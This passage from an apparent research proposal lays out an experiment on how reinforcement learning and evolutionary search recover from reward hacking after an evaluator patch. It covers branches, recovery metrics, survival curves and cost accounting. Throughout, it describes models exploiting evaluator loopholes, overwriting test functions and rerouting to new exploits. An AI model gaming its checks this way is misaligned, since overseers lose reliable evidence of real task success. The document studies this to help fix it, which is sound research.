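The gold evaluator also needs checking. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, people labelled 200 responses without seeing the gold checker's verdicts. They agreed with it on 195, and the other five were correct answers that it rejected for being in the wrong format. In a patch experiment, errors like these would make honest answers look like hacks. If they were more common for one optimizer, that optimizer would seem slower to recover than it was, so the experimenter should check samples from both.

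### Getting both optimizers to the same point

It takes more than one high reading to show that an exploit has taken hold. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests the model on 200 outputs every 10 steps, and counts an exploit as established once its share of those outputs is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests. A patch experiment could set a higher threshold and make the copies once the hack rate has been at least 50% in two consecutive tests.

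Some runs will never learn the exploit. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems with ten random seeds per setting. All ten runs hacked on the hard problems, but only six did on an easier set. At the easier set's rate, an experimenter would have to start about 17 runs to get ten that hack. The experimenter should report both how many runs were started and how many hacked, because the recovery results apply only to the runs that learned the exploit.

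If the exploit is too rare for either optimizer to find, the experimenter can fine-tune the model on examples of it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* did this because only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model matched any of the 14 known patterns. The evolutionary search could use a frozen copy of the same fine-tuned model, so that both optimizers start with the same exposure to the exploit.

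Two optimizers with the same hack rate can differ in how many honest solutions they produce. One might produce 50% hacks and 40% honest solutions, and the other 50% hacks and 5% honest solutions. The second would probably take longer to recover, so the experimenter should record the honest share as well as the hack rate. The experimenter should also repeat the experiment at a hack rate of about 95%, where the theory predicts a larger difference between the optimizers.

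Each copy needs everything that affects the rest of the run. For reinforcement learning, this includes the weights, the running averages kept by the training software and the position in the list of problems. For search, it includes the archive, the stored scores and the division into islands. All copies should also get the problems in the same order. In *SimHack*, four orderings chosen using a simulator delayed hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones.

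The learning rate can distort the results too. *SimHack* and Wong and colleagues lower it gradually during training. If it follows the usual cosine curve and reaches zero at step 400, the rate falls to about 85% of its peak by step 100 and 15% by step 300. A model patched at step 300 would then recover more slowly simply because its weights were changing less. A constant rate, as in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, avoids this problem.

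### The branches

| Branch | Evaluator after the copy | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | Unchanged | Whether hacking would have changed anyway |
| Harmless change | Rewritten, but gives the same scores | Whether the interruption itself has an effect |
| One loophole closed | Rejects the most common exploit | Rerouting |
| All known loopholes closed | Rejects every known exploit | Recovery after an ordinary repair |
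| Gold evaluator | Complete tests | Recovery with the best available evaluator |
| Restart | All known loopholes closed, starting from a copy saved before hacking began | Whether it is better to repair the run or go back |
| Reopening | Original flawed evaluator, after recovery | Rebound |

Beigi and colleagues' copies covered most of these for reinforcement learning, but not the harmless change or the restart.

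The experimenter can check that a change is harmless by rescoring saved attempts and confirming that their scores stay the same. Renaming a test function would be a poor choice of harmless change, because an exploit might depend on the name.

The gold branch needs two sets of complete tests, one for training and one for measurement. Once an optimizer trains on a set, that set is no longer hidden, and the optimizer may find flaws in it.

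The experiment also needs a baseline that trains from the start with the known loopholes closed. Wong and colleagues use one to show how well their model could have learned the task without the loophole. Here, the baseline would define normal success. Opening the loopholes for a copy of it would show how long a system with no history of hacking takes to learn the exploit.

For search, each branch should run twice, once with the old scores kept and once with all stored programs rescored. If the scores are noisy, even the harmless branch needs both versions, because some programs reach the top of an archive through luck and rescoring would lower the scores of some programs that never used the loophole.

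In the reopening branch, stale scores have the opposite effect. Exploits that scored 0 under the repaired evaluator keep that score until someone rescores them, so they would seldom become parents even though they would now succeed.

### What to measure

Let n be the effort spent since the patch, h(n) the hack rate and g(n) the success rate on the gold evaluator. The baseline's rates are h₀ and g₀. The hack rate uses the original flawed evaluator even after the patch. For search, the rates count only newly written programs as attempts, since the archive may contain old ones that are no longer in use.

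**Recovery time** is the smallest n at which, in that test and the next,

h(n) ≤ h₀ + 0.05 and g(n) ≥ 0.9 × g₀

The second condition excludes optimizers that stop hacking without going back to useful work. Requiring two tests reduces the effect of luck. If h₀ is zero and the true hack rate is 8%, a sample of 200 attempts will have a hack rate of 5% or less about 7% of the time, but two samples in a row will both be that low only about 0.5% of the time. For search, the program that the software would return as its best must also pass the gold evaluator.

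**Remaining hack rate** is the average of h over the last five tests of the branch. It shows whether the recovery lasted.

**Area under the hack-rate curve** estimates how many hacks the optimizer produced after the patch. For tests at n₁, n₂ and so on, with n counted in attempts, it is

sum of (hᵢ + hᵢ₊₁)/2 × (nᵢ₊₁ − nᵢ)

If the hack rate falls in a straight line from 50% to zero over 20,000 attempts, the area under the curve is 5,000 hacks. If the rate instead drops to 10% at once and stays there until attempt 20,000, the area is 2,000, although the recovery time is about the same.

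**Share rerouted** compares the patched copy with the unpatched one at the same n:

(increase in use of other loopholes) / (decrease in use of the closed loophole)

If the unpatched copy uses the closed loophole in 50% of attempts and other loopholes in 5%, while the patched copy uses the closed loophole in 2% and others in 35%, then use of the closed loophole is 48 percentage points lower in the patched copy and use of the others is 30 points higher. The share rerouted is 30/48, or about 63%. This measure makes sense only once use of the closed loophole has clearly fallen.

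To find out which loophole a hack uses, the experimenter can rescore it with each known loophole closed in turn. If the hack fails only when a particular loophole is closed, it depends on that one. If it passes each of these tests but fails when all the known loopholes are closed at once, it can use more than one. If it passes even with all of them closed, it uses an unknown loophole.

**Rebound time** is the effort between reopening the loopholes and the first of two consecutive tests with a hack rate of at least 25%, the threshold Beigi and colleagues used. The experimenter should divide it by the effort the baseline takes to reach the same level. A ratio of 1 would mean that the history of hacking made no difference. If the ratio is below 1, the comparison with a model that knows about the exploit but never earned reward from it would help explain why.

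Researchers also disagree about what to call a hack. When a program solves the problem but also replaces the test function with a weaker one, *SimHack* counts it as a hack, while *Countdown-Code* counts only attempts that fail the real task. Wong and colleagues put such programs in a separate category. When they removed every successful hack from training, hacking still took over in four of ten runs. The training data still included attempts to replace the tests that had failed or had come with a correct solution. After a patch, the hack rate could likewise be low while many programs still contain the exploit, so the experimenter should report these programs separately.

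### Runs that never recover

Some copies won't have recovered when the budget runs out. Their recovery time is *censored*, meaning the experimenter knows only that it is longer than the budget. Leaving these copies out makes an optimizer look faster than it is. Assigning them the final time, as *SimHack* does for runs that never start hacking, makes the average depend on when the experiment stopped.

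In an invented example, each optimizer has ten runs and a limit of 24 hours. Six of the evolutionary search runs recover, after 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 hours. Nine of the reinforcement learning runs recover, after 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15 hours.

| Treatment of unrecovered runs | Search, average hours | Reinforcement learning, average hours |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 3.2 | 8.7 |
| Count them as 24 hours | 11.5 | 10.2 |
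| Stop the experiment at 12 hours and count them as 12 | 6.7 | 8.7 |

The same runs make reinforcement learning look faster with a 24-hour limit and slower with a 12-hour limit. *SimHack*'s results may have a related problem. For the recipe with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the simulator and a sample of real runs both predict the median onset with exactly zero error. Most likely, most of those runs never reached the threshold, and the same final step was recorded as the onset for all of them.

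A *survival curve* avoids the problem by showing the share of runs that have not yet recovered at each time:

| Hours since the patch | Searches not yet recovered | Reinforcement learning runs not yet recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% |
| 6 | 40% | 70% |
| 9 | 40% | 40% |
| 12 | 40% | 20% |
| 24 | 40% | 10% |

The search usually recovers sooner, but it is also more likely to get stuck. An engineer who can restart a stuck search cheaply might still choose it. (With only ten runs each, nine recoveries against six could easily be due to chance.)

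If some runs end early, for example because of a hardware fault, the Kaplan–Meier method still gives a usable curve. At each time when a run recovers, it multiplies the previous value by

1 − (runs that recover at that time) / (runs still being followed and not yet recovered)

Suppose the reinforcement learning run that took 15 hours had crashed at 6.5 hours. Three runs would have recovered by then, and six others would not have. When one of those six recovers at 7 hours, the curve falls from 70% to 70% × 5/6, or 58%.

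This method assumes that the runs that ended early would have done about as well as the others. That is reasonable when a hardware fault ended the run, but not when the model collapsed into producing nonsense, because a collapsed model has a low hack rate and no prospect of doing useful work. Wong and colleagues saw such a collapse in 12 of their 670 runs and counted it as a failure. A patch experiment should likewise keep collapsed runs in the curve as unrecovered.

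Runs that reroute shouldn't be censored either. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* censors an exploit when a rival exploit takes hold first, which suits its question about what makes each exploit succeed. Here, censoring rerouted runs would estimate how fast an optimizer would recover if it couldn't reroute, and an engineer can't assume that rerouting is impossible.

### How many runs are enough

*SimHack* indicates how much runs of the same recipe can differ. It trained ten runs with each of eight recipes, repeatedly split each ten into two groups of five, and used one group to predict the median onset of the other. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for one recipe. Recovery times may vary less than onset times, because the model no longer has to discover anything, but five runs per optimizer would probably be too few to distinguish a recovery time of 20 steps from one of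 24.

Even ten runs per set of problems can leave a large difference uncertain. Wong and colleagues saw hacking in six of ten runs on one set and in all ten on the other, but if the two sets were equally likely to cause hacking, chance would still produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. Their evidence that hacking started later on the easier problems is stronger.

Copies of the same run also aren't independent. If one parent run kept an unusual number of honest solutions, all its copies would recover quickly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* had this problem because 33 of its main runs started from three fine-tuned models, so the researchers also counted their results by starting model. In a patch experiment, ten parents with one copy per branch would be much more informative than one parent with ten copies per branch. Comparing copies of the same parent across branches would then remove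 much of the variation between parents.

Ten parents, ten baselines and seven branches per parent make 90 reinforcement learning runs. *SimHack*'s runs with a 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 GPU-hours each on Nvidia A100s, so the total would be about 4,400 GPU-hours if every run were as long as those. That is a lot of compute, but about half of what went into the *SimHack* dataset. *SimHack*'s runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 13 GPU-hours each, so using a model of that size would reduce the total to about 1,200.

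### Predicting the next exploit

The experimenter should also write down in advance which loophole each patched copy will turn to. Otherwise, it is easy to explain any result afterwards. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* makes such predictions from a loophole's *exposure*, the number of rewarded exploits it produces per training step at the start:

exposure = attempts per step × share that use the loophole × chance that the evaluator accepts them

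Suppose a copy makes 1,024 attempts per step. It uses loophole B in 0.5% of them, with an 80% chance of success, and loophole C in 1%, with a 30% chance. B's exposure is 4.1 and C's is 3.1, so the copy should turn to B.

In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the first to do so was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right exploit in only six of those runs. The researchers then repeated four runs with one pattern blocked, after predicting which exploit would take hold first and within what range of steps. They predicted the right exploit in three of the four runs, and in all three it took hold within the predicted range.

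The judge accepted the predicted exploit 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the model's ordinary responses, so the extra reward for using the exploit was too small for training to reinforce it much.

This matters more after a patch, because the patch changes the average. If the main exploit had kept the average score at 0.8, training would have been discouraging an exploit with a 30% success rate. Once the patch lowers the average to 0.1, that exploit is well above average and training starts to reinforce it. Before letting the copy continue, the experimenter should calculate exposure with the patched evaluator and compare each loophole's success rate with the new average.

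The researchers blocked the patterns from the start of training, so their results don't show whether the method works when the patch is made mid-run. Program search would also need a different version of the method, because an exploit in the archive can produce many descendants even if the language model rarely generates it from scratch.

The same experiments suggest how long the branches should be. Exploits with an exposure of about 3.3 took 50 or 60 steps to take hold, and in one run a second exploit took hold 130 steps after the first. A branch that stopped 20 steps after the patch could miss both kinds of rerouting.

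### Counting the effort

Which optimizer recovers faster can depend on the unit of measurement. In an invented example, reinforcement learning recovers in 20 steps of 1,024 rollouts, and each rollout answers one problem. The search rescores 500 old programs, then recovers in 30 generations of 100 new ones, and the evaluator runs each program on 50 problems. The search therefore generates fewer samples (3,000 programs against 20,480 rollouts) but needs more evaluations on individual problems (175,000 against 20,480).

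| Unit | Reinforcement learning | Search | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers or programs written by the language model | 20,480 | 3,000 | Search |
| Attempts scored, including old programs | 20,480 | 3,500 | Search |
| Evaluations of one attempt on one problem | 20,480 | 175,000 | Reinforcement learning |

Evolutionary search needs about a sixth as many attempts as reinforcement learning but more than eight times as many evaluations. It would need fewer evaluations only if each program were tested on five problems or fewer.

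A total cost is more useful than any one of these counts. If writing an answer or program costs w, one evaluation costs e and one update of the weights costs u, then

cost of reinforcement learning = 20,480w + 20,480e + 20u

cost of search = 3,000w + 175,000e

Ignoring reinforcement learning's updates, the search uses less compute if writing a candidate takes more compute than about nine evaluations. Counting the updates favours the search further. On coding problems with fast tests, writing candidates probably takes most of the compute, so the search could well use less overall. Reinforcement learning would have the advantage in a system like CacheCraft, where each evaluation runs a language model on long prompts.

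The experimenter should publish all the counts, because other people's costs will differ. The counts should exclude gold tests used only for measurement, since an engineer repairing a real run wouldn't need them. Elapsed time is worth reporting too, but it depends heavily on how many evaluations the hardware can run at once.

### What the results would mean

The result would favour evolutionary search if search recovered using fewer total resources than reinforcement learning, in at least as large a share of runs and with no more rerouting. If it did so only after an engineer rescored the archive, the advantage would still be useful in practice, but it would depend on that maintenance and not on selection alone.

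The result would favour reinforcement learning if it recovered in most runs while evolutionary search often stayed stuck, even with a rescored archive. The case would be stronger if reinforcement learning also returned to the exploit no faster than the baseline when the loophole was reopened. If reinforcement learning recovered sooner than the search but also relapsed sooner, the choice between them would depend on how often loopholes reopen.

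Several outcomes would say little about either optimizer:

- **Neither recovers with the gold evaluator.** The task is probably too hard, or honest solutions had become too rare before the patch.
- **Both recover by the first test.** The tests were too far apart to measure the difference, or the exploit had barely taken hold.
- **Hacking falls just as much without a patch or after a harmless change.** Something other than the repair caused the improvement.
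- **The cheaper optimizer changes with small changes in the assumed costs.** The experiment has measured both, but there is no overall winner.

Even a clear difference in recovery between program search and reinforcement learning wouldn't show whether the search method or the form of storage caused it. Adding an evolution strategy, which combines a population search with storage in weights, would help separate the two. Storage would be the likelier explanation if the evolution strategy recovered at about the same rate as reinforcement learning, and the search method would be if it behaved more like program search.
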